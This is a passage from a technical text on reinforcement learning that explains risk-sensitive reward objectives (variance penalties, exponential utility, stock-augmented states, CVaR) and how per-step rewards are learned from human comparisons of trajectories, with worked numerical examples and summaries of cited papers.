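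The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that cannot occur in a given environment. If it covered only the sequences that can occur, it would have an exception. When the environment branches like a tree, with only one route to each state, the state already records the whole past, so a new reward can transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward wouldn't carry over to another environment. But it suggests a remedy, which is to have the state record only the part of the past that affects the designer's attitude to risk.

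For a square-root utility, that part is the total so far. Suppose the agent can take a certain 4 or an even chance of 10 or 0. With nothing collected yet, the certain 4 is better, with an expected utility of 2 against 1.58 for the gamble. With 100 already collected, the gamble is better, with 10.24 against 10.20. The ranking depends on what the agent has already collected, so the utility violates memorylessness, and even a step-dependent discount can't represent it without a larger state.

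### A variance penalty and past luck

A popular way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a multiple of the return's variance from its mean. Suppose the multiple is 0.2, a fair coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 10 or 0, and the agent can then accept or refuse a further 4.

| Plan | Total after 10 | Total after 0 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 4 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 4.0 |
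| Never take it | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Take it only after 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Take it only after 10 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 49 | −2.8 |

The best plan takes the 4 after bad luck and refuses it after good luck. If the state doesn't include the first payment, no Markov reward can make this the only optimal plan.

That is no great loss, because the plan is bad. Compared with always taking the 4, it leaves the agent worse off when the coin pays 10 and no better off when it pays 0. The agent would also abandon the plan if it recalculated after the coin had landed, since no variance would remain and taking the 4 would only raise its total. Anyone who uses this penalty probably wants to avoid low totals, and an objective that penalises low totals directly would suit that aim better.

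A designer who insists on the variance can still compute the best plan with expected utilities. The variance is the smallest possible value of $\mathbb{E}[(G-m)^2]$ over all choices of $m$, so the score is the largest possible value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G - 0.2\,(G-m)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $m$, this is the expected value of an ordinary function of the total. With $m = 7$, the totals 10 and 4 are worth 8.2 and 2.2, which average 5.2 as in the table. The designer finds the best plan for each $m$, then picks the best $m$.

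The variance of a given policy's return is much easier to compute than to optimise. Researchers have known since the 1980s how to compute it with a recursion like the Bellman equation (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023, *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*). A team can therefore train several policies on an ordinary objective, then compare their variances before choosing one.

### The exponential exception

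One family of curved utilities needs no extra memory. For an undiscounted total $G$, let $u(G) = 1 - e^{-kG}$, where a larger $k$ means more caution. If a step pays $r$, then

$$u(r + \text{rest}) = (1 - e^{-kr}) + e^{-kr}\,u(\text{rest}).$$

This is an affine reward whose additive term is $1 - e^{-kr}$ and whose multiplier is $e^{-kr}$. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires the same constant discount for both rewards. The utility $1 - 2^{-x}$ from the earlier discussion of certain totals belongs to this family.

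With $k = 0.1$, a payment of 10 has a reward of 0.632 and a multiplier of 0.368. Two such payments are worth 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865. Lottery A, which pays both or neither, is worth 0.43, while lottery B is worth 0.63. If payments are never negative, the multiplier is at most 1, and the utility also fits the Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues. A loss of 10 would have a multiplier of 2.72, which is above the theorem's limit.

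Ronald Howard and James Matheson published a Bellman equation for this utility in 1972. When the payment depends only on the state and action, it is

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{k}\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-k\,v(s')} \Big].$$

The values are now in the same units as the payments. This equation replaces the ordinary equation's mean of the next values with the certain amount that is as good as the gamble between them. With $k = 0.1$, an even chance of 10 or 0 counts as 3.80 instead of 5. As $k$ approaches 0, the equation approaches the ordinary one.

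Under exponential utility, if returns follow a normal distribution, the certain equivalent is the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance. Exponential utility therefore has much of the effect people want from a variance penalty, and it never favors refusing a free payment.

Exponential utility is convenient, but it makes the agent treat a gamble the same way whether it has collected nothing or a million, which is reasonable for small stakes and odd for large ones. With $k = 0.1$, an even chance of 0 or a prize of any size is worth less to the agent than a guaranteed 6.93. A designer who picks $k$ to get sensible caution about small payments may end up with an agent that ignores huge ones.

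Marthe and colleagues prove that, in problems with a deadline and no discount, exponential utility is the only curved utility that a backward calculation can always optimise without extra memory. Their calculation keeps the entire distribution of the remaining return in each state, so it loses no information about the future. Even so, among scores that change only slightly when the distribution of returns changes slightly, only the expected total and exponential utility always work, apart from rescalings that leave every ranking unchanged.

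The proof uses two conditions that any such score must meet. One is essentially the independence axiom, because the choice in one possible next state can't depend on what would happen in the others. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the score must then be equivalent to the expected value of some utility $f$. The other condition is that adding the same amount $c$ to every return never reverses a ranking, because the calculation doesn't know how much the agent has already collected. The utilities $f(x)$ and $f(x+c)$ must therefore represent the same preferences, which means that

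$$f(x + c) = \alpha(c)\,f(x) + \beta(c), \qquad \alpha(c) > 0.$$

The only continuous solutions, apart from constants, are straight lines and exponentials.

The result bears on the common practice of learning the distribution of returns and then choosing actions by a different risk measure in each state. Marthe and colleagues point out that algorithms that do this can't guarantee the best policy by that measure, though some experiments found that they improved the average return. Using the risk measure may simply have made the agents explore more usefully.

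Discounting also removes the exception for exponential utility. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gamble ten steps into the run affects the total 35% as much as the same gamble at the start, so the agent should use 35% of the original $k$ for it. Marthe and colleagues cite a 1987 method of this kind by Chung and Sobel. It works, but the best action then depends on the time as well as the state.

### Adding the stock to the state

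For other utilities of the total, the agent needs memory, but it often only has to remember the stock, which is the total so far. The designer adds the stock to the state and makes each reward the change in utility that the new payment causes. This is the same construction as for whole histories, except that the agent remembers a total instead of every step.

For a square-root utility and payments of 10 and 10, the rewards are √10 − 0 = 3.16 and √20 − √10 = 1.31. They add up to √20 = 4.47, the utility of the whole run. An ordinary learning algorithm that maximises their expected sum will therefore choose lottery B over lottery A.

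Over 20 steps that each pay 10 or 0, there are 21 possible totals but more than a million possible sequences of payments. The rule "reward the change in the square root of the stock" also avoids Skalse and Abate's objection to the tree. It is defined without reference to particular states or transition probabilities, so it can be used in any environment where the agent can observe the payments.

With a discount, the stock needs a small adjustment. Ávila Pires and colleagues update it by

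$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma},$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the payment that follows step $t$. Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the stock in the units of the next step. With a factor of 0.9, a payment of 9 leads to a stock of 10, because 10 at the next step is worth 9 now. At any time, the stock plus the remaining return equals the starting stock plus the full return, multiplied by $\gamma^{-t}$. The agent can then influence the final result by controlling the stock plus whatever is still to come.

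Ávila Pires and colleagues credit the stock to work by Bäuerle and Ott from 2011 and extend it to a wide class of objectives. Their algorithm stores a distribution of remaining returns for every combination of state and stock. It repeatedly improves the choice of action according to the designer's score for the stock plus the remaining return. The score has to meet these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | When the guarantee uses it |
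|---|---|---|
| Indifference to mixtures | If one plan scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does so from a random one | Always |
| Indifference to the discount | Multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a comparison | With a factor below 1 |
| Lipschitz continuity | The score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution | Without a deadline |

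If the task has a deadline, the algorithm finds an optimal policy after as many rounds as there are steps. If there is no deadline and the factor is below 1, the bound on the shortfall is multiplied by that factor each round. With a factor of 0.9, it falls to a hundredth of its initial size after about 44 rounds.

The algorithm needs the score to be indifferent to both mixtures and the discount. If a score violates either condition, there is an environment where choosing the best-looking next action leads to a worse result, even when the agent starts from correct values. Whether the algorithm also needs Lipschitz continuity is an open question, but Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example of how it can fail without it. Suppose an agent can either end the run with a reward of 1 or wait, and it maximizes the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability,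 so the agent may wait forever and receive no reward.

An expected utility $f$ always satisfies indifference to mixtures. It satisfies indifference to the discount if, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0).$$

The square root meets the condition with $\alpha = \sqrt{\gamma}$. But it is infinitely steep at 0, so it isn't Lipschitz, and the guarantee holds for it only in tasks with a deadline. Exponential utility fails the condition whenever the discount factor is below 1. A designer who needs exponential utility can also store the discount accumulated so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues mention earlier methods that do this, and suspect that the extra number is why those methods don't need the condition.

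When $f$ meets the conditions, an ordinary reward does the job. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the right reward, up to scale, is

$$\alpha f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t) + (1-\alpha) f(0),$$

and that the agent should discount it by $\alpha$. With no discount, $\alpha = 1$ and the reward is simply the change in utility. With a square root and a factor of 0.81, $\alpha$ is 0.9. Two payments of 10 then give rewards of 3.16 and 1.21, and 3.16 + 0.9 × 1.21 = 4.25, which is the square root of the discounted total, 18.1. An engineer who kept the factor of 0.81 for the new rewards would be training the agent on a different objective.

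Rewards of this kind can represent only expected utilities. When there is a deadline and no discount, the algorithm that stores distributions can handle slightly more, such as a score of 1 for policies certain to avoid a negative total and 0 for all others.

### The worst few percent of runs

*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction $\tau$ of runs. Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability 0.1, 4 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. Its CVaR at 20% is the mean of 0 and 4, which is 2.

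No fixed utility of the total gives this number, because the cut-off for "worst" depends on the policy. But the cut-off can become a separate choice:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \Big( b - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \Big).$$

In the example, $b = 4$ gives 4 − 5 × (0.1 × 4) = 2, which is the right answer. Setting $b = 2$ gives 1, and $b = 12$ gives −6.

For a fixed $b$, the designer only has to minimise the expected shortfall below $b$, which is an expected utility. If the agent starts with a stock of $-b$, the stock tracks how far the agent is from the target. Bäuerle and Ott developed the stock for this problem. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their algorithm, with a search over a grid of starting stocks, can get as close to the best CVaR as the designer wants. How wide the grid has to be depends on the problem.

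The agent's plan is consistent because the target $b$ stays the same throughout the run. Someone who recalculated the worst 20% halfway through would usually choose a new target and might change course. The designer should therefore be sure that they care about the worst runs as judged from the start. CVaR also leaves out everything above the cut-off, so two policies with the same bad runs get the same score, however good their other runs are.

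Reversing the formula gives the mean over the *best* fraction of runs. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest using this version for scientific discovery, where one exceptional solution is very valuable and researchers can discard the bad ones.

### What trained agents did with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea with a neural-network agent called DηN, which receives the stock as an extra input and estimates the distribution of returns for each action. They trained it 30 times on each of several four-by-four grids.

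In one grid with a discount factor of 0.997, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. It aimed for a return as close as possible to a target. The same trained agent could aim for any target, because only its starting stock changed. For targets of 7, 3 and −8, it averaged 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. In a second grid with a discount factor of 0.5, it hit targets from 1 down to 0.06 almost exactly by waiting until discounting had reduced a reward to the right size.

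Another grid, which tested CVaR, had a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 half of the time. The agent usually took the safe exit when $\tau$ was small, and took the risky one more often as $\tau$ rose. In some runs its return was 0, which is a bad result at any $\tau$. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the choice of starting stock. If the agent estimates that no action will miss the target, it moves at random. Its negative stock is then divided by the discount factor at each step and grows in size until no reward can offset it.

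In the grid for risk-seeking agents, the riskiest route had three cells that each gave a reward of 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The safest routes gave three guaranteed rewards of 1. With $\tau$ at 0.1 or below, the agent got the maximum of about 4.5 in roughly an eighth of runs, as expected on the riskiest route. It got nothing in only about 3% of runs, rather than the eighth expected if it had always stayed on that route. After a first failure the target was out of reach, so all actions seemed equally good and the agent moved at random, sometimes into cells with guaranteed rewards. When $\tau$ was close to 1, the agent should have been almost indifferent to risk, but it averaged 2.6 when 2.99 was possible.

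The most demanding test used the video game Pong, in which the agent sees only the screen and gets 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. The agent again had to produce a given discounted score, which sometimes meant losing points on purpose.

| Target score | Average score | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
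| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues had to shorten the games from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds. The agent acted 15 times a second, so with a discount factor of 0.997, a point scored after 25 seconds counted as only 0.32, and later points would have barely affected the objective. They also had to rewrite the recorded games during training, replacing the stock at the start of each stretch of play and recalculating the later ones. This gave them correct examples for many stocks from a single recording, and they couldn't reproduce the results without it. They suspect that the target of 4 failed because too little of the data showed how to reach such a high score.

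The Pong experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to use a stock when working from images. It is weaker evidence about risk, because the task was to hit a target, and all the tests of cautious and risk-seeking behaviour took place on small grids.

### Other kinds of memory

The same method works for objectives that aren't functions of the total. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) let the objective be any function of the sequence of original rewards. The new reward at each step is the change in that function's value, and the state includes whatever the agent needs to calculate the change.

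| Objective for the run | Memory in the state | Reward for a payment $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the total | Total so far, $c$ | $\sqrt{c+r} - \sqrt{c}$ |
| Largest payment | Largest so far, $m$ | $\max(0,\ r - m)$ |
| Smallest payment | Smallest so far, $m$ | $\min(0,\ r - m)$ |
| Product of the payments | Product so far, $h$ | $hr - h$ |
| Mean payment | Total and number of payments | Change in the mean |
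| Mean divided by standard deviation | Mean, mean square and number of payments | Change in the ratio |

(For the largest and smallest payments, the first payment counts in full.)

The agent needs this memory as soon as chance is involved. Suppose the objective is the smallest payment the agent receives. The same objective can be used to score a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. The agent can choose a certain payment of −1 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a payment of 1, the gamble is better because its expected minimum is 0.7. After a payment of −1, the gamble's expected minimum is −1.1, so the certain −1 is better. Nägele and colleagues use a two-step problem of this kind to show that earlier methods, which leave out the memory, can fail to find the best policy.

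They also trained a simulated lunar lander with a penalty on its highest speed during the flight. The highest speed matters if the danger is overheating. These agents consistently achieved a better trade-off between top speed and landing score than agents trained with the usual substitute, a penalty on squared speed at every step.

The investment results were less encouraging. The *Sharpe ratio* is the mean of a portfolio's returns divided by their standard deviation. Training on the exact ratio instead of a standard approximation raised the agents' score from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years. In later test years, the two methods scored 0.51 and 0.53, so the exact objective had helped the agents fit the past without making them better investors.

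Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, try to avoid enlarging the state. Many summaries of a sequence can be calculated backwards, one payment at a time. For the maximum, the value of a run is the larger of the next payment and the value of the rest. Replacing the addition in the Bellman equation with such a rule gives a new equation over the original states. The choice of rule can change which route is best. For example, if one route pays 1, 3 and 5, a second pays 4 and 4, and a third pays 0 and 6, the first has the largest sum, the second has the largest minimum and the third has the largest maximum.

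The shortcut can fail in a random environment, where the expected maximum can differ from the maximum of the expectations. If the next payment is 5 and the one after it is 10 or 0 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 7.5, but averaging the later payment first gives 5. Tang and colleagues extend their equations to whole distributions, which solves this problem for a fixed policy, and leave a full investigation of random environments to future work.

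An agent can choose the wrong action even when nothing is random, because the remaining payments that score best on their own don't always give the best overall score. Suppose the agent maximises the mean payment and its first payment was 0. It can finish with one payment of 10 or nine payments of 9. The payment of 10 has the higher mean on its own, but with the first payment included, the means are 5 and 8.1. To choose correctly, the agent has to know how many payments it has already received.

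Tang and colleagues also trained a lunar lander to maximise its discounted sum of rewards minus the variance of the rewards within the flight. The lander stayed in the air until the simulation ended. Landing and crashing both bring a reward of large magnitude, which raises the variance, so the agent had learned to avoid both. On the investment task, their method reached an average test ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for the method of Nägele and colleagues. Their ranking is uncertain because each method had only five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79.

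Sometimes a few categories are enough, and the reward machines from the earlier comparison of objectives can store them. Skalse and Abate mention that Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed these machines for tasks that no Markov reward can express. A reward machine moves from one memory state to another when an event occurs, such as picking up a part. The furniture robot that needs two matching brackets could use one memory state for "no bracket" and another for "one bracket".

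A reward machine can also represent some attitudes to risk. One example is the earlier agent that should maximise its probability of collecting at least 5. If payments are whole numbers and never negative, six memory states are enough, for totals of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more". The agent gets a reward of 1 when it enters the last state and 0 otherwise. A utility that keeps rising, like the square root, needs a separate memory state for every possible total, unless the designer rounds.

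### What the memory costs

How much the state grows depends on the payments and the objective. In the earlier problem with 100 states and 20 steps, the ordinary Bellman equation needed 2,000 comparisons. If every step pays 10 or 0, the stock has one possible value at the first step, two at the second and 20 at the last, so the number of comparisons rises to 21,000. With payments of many different sizes, the number of possible stocks can double or more at every step. For an objective such as the median payment, the agent may have to remember almost the whole list of payments.

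Learning also becomes harder, since the agent needs experience with many stocks in each state. The rewritten recordings in Pong worked because the stock didn't affect the game. If a robot's rewards are also its battery charge, a recording made with a full battery doesn't show what would have happened with an empty one.

A steep utility magnifies the effect of small errors. Ávila Pires and colleagues gave DηN the task of collecting a minimum amount in one of their grids and then finishing quickly, with a weight of 50 on any shortfall. When the minimum was 1, the best policy needed at most 8 steps, but the agent took 11.6 on average. Raising the weight to 500 should have made little difference to a perfect agent, but DηN became more cautious and often went to collect extra rewards even when the minimum was 0.

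The designer also has to keep the memory available after training. A robot that loses its stock when it restarts will behave as though its luck so far had been neutral.

The rewards also become harder to interpret, because the reward for a payment now depends on the stock. In the square-root example, a payment of 10 produced a reward of 3.16 when it came first and 1.31 when it came second. The objective is a sum over the steps of the enlarged problem, but in the original problem it is still the square root of a total. An engineer who inspects average rewards by state, or reuses the rewards in a system without a stock, will get misleading numbers.

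Finally, the designer must decide when the stock resets to zero. A delivery robot can make up for a bad day later in the month if its stock resets monthly, but not if it resets every morning. If the stock resets before every step, each payment of 10 adds 3.16 regardless of what came before. The total is then the ordinary sum of per-step square roots, and lotteries A and B tie again.

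## Learning per-step rewards from comparisons of trajectories

So far the designer has known what to put into the reward. Nobody has a good formula for scoring a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to turn such judgements into per-step rewards for agents built from large neural networks.

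### The standard procedure

1. The agent acts, and software cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recordings.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them. The software discards the pairs nobody could compare.
3. A neural network $\hat r$ gives every step a reward. Training adjusts the network until the sums of these rewards predict the person's answers.
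4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the predicted rewards. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference of their scores. The score of a clip is the sum of its rewards:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^B_t, a^B_t).$$

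If clip A has rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and clip B has 1, 1 and −1, the sums are 3 and 1. The log-odds that a person prefers A are the difference, 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If the person picks B, training pushes every reward in A down and every reward in B up, all equally hard. One comparison therefore can't show which moment mattered. Learning that takes many clips in which the same moment appears alongside different ones.

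With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Summing rewards without a discount assumes that people don't care when something happens within a clip, but this hardly matters when clips last two seconds.

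The formula is still standard. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods for learning rewards from preferences follow it closely, and its own method changes the training loss but keeps the sum. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted version to train an off-road robot in simulation from 350 comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same model to learn a correction, which it adds to a hand-written reward.

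### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of -1 and a coin gives a reward of 1. The table compares this reward with the same reward plus 2 at every step.

| | Original reward | Original plus 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step clip with one coin | −2 | 4 |
| Three-step clip with no coin | −3 | 3 |
| Predicted share preferring the coin | 73% | 73% |
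| Run that exits after 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Run that wanders for 50 steps | −50 | 50 |

The two rewards make the same prediction for every pair of three-step clips, so no number of answers can distinguish them. But an agent would leave to maximize one and stay to maximize the other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, repeatedly ran into this problem in their experiments. The problem disappears if all runs have the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every run. Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their tasks. They also shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, which fixes the constant, but the answers give no reason to choose that value.

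A better fix is to let some clips continue past the end of the run, with the reward fixed at 0 for every step after it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). A three-step clip that exits after one step contains one real step and two zeros. Adding 2 to the reward of each real step raises this clip's sum by 2 and an ordinary clip's sum by 6, so we can now infer the right constant from the answers.

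Risk is harder, because people's preferences between runs don't determine which gambles they would take. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble has even chances of winning or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, people who never make mistakes prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss.

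The Bradley–Terry model gets around this by treating the frequency of an answer as the strength of a preference. Suppose 73% of answers favour the safe clip over the losing one. Then the learned reward favours the gamble if more than 73% of answers favour the winning clip over the safe one. It therefore favours the gamble for a win of 11, which corresponds to 75%, but not for a win of 9, which corresponds to 71%. These percentages are a weak basis for a decision about risk, because they may mostly reflect how easy the clips are to tell apart. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured strength of preference by offering gambles, and their scale may not agree with one based on answer frequencies.

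The answers may also fail to determine how reward is split between steps. If every clip that shows a robot reaching for a cup also shows it grasping the cup, only the sum of the two rewards affects the predictions. Rewards of 3 for reaching and 0 for grasping fit the answers as well as 0 and 3, but the first pair may teach the robot to reach repeatedly without grasping anything. Nayak and colleagues penalise large rewards and sudden changes between neighbouring steps. This determines the split, but it also favours spreading the negative reward for a collision over the steps around it. Including clips in which the robot reaches and misses would let the answers determine the split instead.

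### Do people add up rewards?

The model also assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the exit is five moves away. One clip shows two moves towards the exit and another shows two moves away from it. Both sums are −2, so the model predicts an even split, but almost everyone would prefer the clip that shows progress.

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. If nothing is random,

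$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. The clip that approaches the exit has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of the sum, the model gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning. In random environments, the definition uses the expected result of each action, so buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one have the same regret.

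To compare the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After practising on the map, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The final data set had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
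|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a probability and is approximate, because some people answered "same". The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A more direct test groups pairs that have the same difference between their two sums. If people only added up rewards, the values of the start and end states would have no effect within a group. In the two groups large enough to test, these values correlated with the answers at 0.3 or more.

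This is good evidence against the plain sum, at least for people who know the map, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. Nothing on the grid was random, so the study can't distinguish people who judge the quality of decisions from people who judge where the van ended up.

With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed model, and with 181 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed model, and without those pairs its policy did worse than driving at random. A practical drawback of regret is that the best return from every state has to be estimated again whenever the learned reward changes.

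### Fitting a sum to people who look ahead

Knox and colleagues (2023) show that if people judge by regret and an engineer fits a plain sum, the network learns the *optimal advantage* rather than the reward. The optimal advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same state. In the maze, a move towards the exit scores 0, standing still scores −1 and a move away scores −2.

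Training an agent on these scores works surprisingly well. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the optimal policies don't change and the agent can find them without planning ahead. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the summed model has been so successful even though it describes people's preferences poorly.

The undetermined constant can still make the agent behave badly. If the fit adds 0.5 to every score, stepping towards the exit and back totals 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so an agent that maximizes its total score leaves. If the fit adds 1.5, the same loop totals 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and that agent can go back and forth forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step heads for the exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grids and found 75 in which the two kinds of agent performed differently. In 73 of those,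 the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better. Including steps after the end of a run moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not to 0.

Advantages also depend on the layout of the maze. If a shortcut opens, an agent that follows the old advantages will still take the old route, while one that maximizes the true reward of −1 per step would take the shortcut.

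Another weakness of regret is that it assumes people know the best way to act. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to a treasure, and so prefers clips in which the robot heads left. An engineer who fits a regret model using the true map will conclude that the left edge is valuable in itself.

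Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, $\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the person's forecast, right or wrong, of what will follow. The network learns $V$ and $r$ together. In the example, the mistake about the edge ends up in $V$, and the engineer can discard $V$ and train the agent on $r$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a correct reward if people use the same rules to imagine how every clip continues and expect the starting point not to matter in the long run. Their runs never end, so the undetermined constant does no harm.

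The table shows when a learned reward is right for the person's goals, given unlimited answers and an engineer who knows how the environment works.

| How people judge | Engineer fits the sum | Engineer fits regret | Engineer fits the sum plus a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
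| Sum plus a forecast | No | No | Yes |

The forecast looks like the safest choice, but it needs a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method in a simulation with only 25 positions and two artificial judges with different beliefs. It recovered the same reward from both judges, but needed about 15,000 answers from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not test it on people.

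They do cite one result of Christiano and colleagues as a sign that people anticipate later rewards. Some of the learned rewards were positive for behaviour that usually came before a high reward. But Christiano and colleagues suggested this to explain the results of agents trained on 1,400 computer-generated answers, which depended only on the true rewards within each clip. So the fitting procedure can produce this pattern even when nobody looks ahead.

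Choosing pairs for which the forecast doesn't matter is often easier. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels, and learning was faster in the simulation when all clips ended in the same state. If the two clips also start in the same state and nothing is random, the sum, regret and the bootstrapped return all make the same prediction. Comparing complete runs from the same start has a similar effect, because nothing follows a complete run. *Repairing Reward Functions*, the 2025 paper on correcting handwritten rewards, uses complete runs partly because of doubts about how people judge clips. However, complete runs take longer to watch, and Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame.

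Another possibility is to change how people judge, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each clip's sum or regret, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their answers towards that measure. When people learned the method on the delivery map and then judged clips of a spaceship game, training in sums carried over but training in regret did not, possibly because the regret training had tired them out. Even in the original task, training people to use sums made their answers fit the summed model better, but the rewards learned from those answers produced comparatively poor policies.

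### Rewards with memory

Looking ahead doesn't explain every failure. For the furniture robot that needs two matching brackets, getting a bracket should earn more reward if it already has one, so the reward has to depend on the past. The simplest remedy is to base the reward on a short window of recent observations. For video games, Christiano and colleagues used the last four observations instead of one, which captures the speed of a ball but not something that happened a minute ago.

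*Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the plain sum with $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, where each reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything up to step $t$ and each weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. *PEARL* (2023), a paper on robotic manipulation, writes these weights as a softmax, so giving one step more weight leaves less for the others. Suppose a clip has rewards of 2, 2 and −3, where the last is for a collision. The plain sum is 1, which ranks the clip above one whose rewards are all zero. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is −2, which ranks it below.

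*Preference Transformer* used real human preferences to train agents on complex navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks. The weights suit goals in which a few critical moments decide how people judge the whole clip. But a weight that depends on the whole clip can't be computed until the clip ends, so the designer still has to decide what reward to give the agent at each step.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, score every beginning of a run, from the first observation up to step $i$, and add the scores:

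$$r(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g(o_1, \dots, o_i).$$

People compare complete runs on qualities they name themselves, such as speed or carefulness, and $g$ also takes the name of the quality as input. On six manipulation tasks, two of them simulated, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used success labels or a single overall preference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, so most of this gain may come from using separate qualities.

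This sum doesn't restrict the total because, as with rewards that may depend on the whole past, $g$ can be the change in any score for the run so far. So a good fit isn't evidence that rewards for single steps would work. Torne and colleagues don't need such rewards, because they train the robot to imitate recorded runs given their total scores, then run it with high scores as input.

If the designer can describe the task as a sequence of subgoals, a program can make the comparisons. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite automaton, which tracks completed subgoals as a reward machine does. One of its scores multiplies the number of subgoals completed in the right order by a large weight, then subtracts a small multiple of the distance to the next subgoal. Suppose the agent must fetch a key and then open a door, and the weights are 100 and 1. A run that gets the key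 and ends five cells from the door scores 95. A run that goes straight to the door and ends eight cells from the key scores −8.

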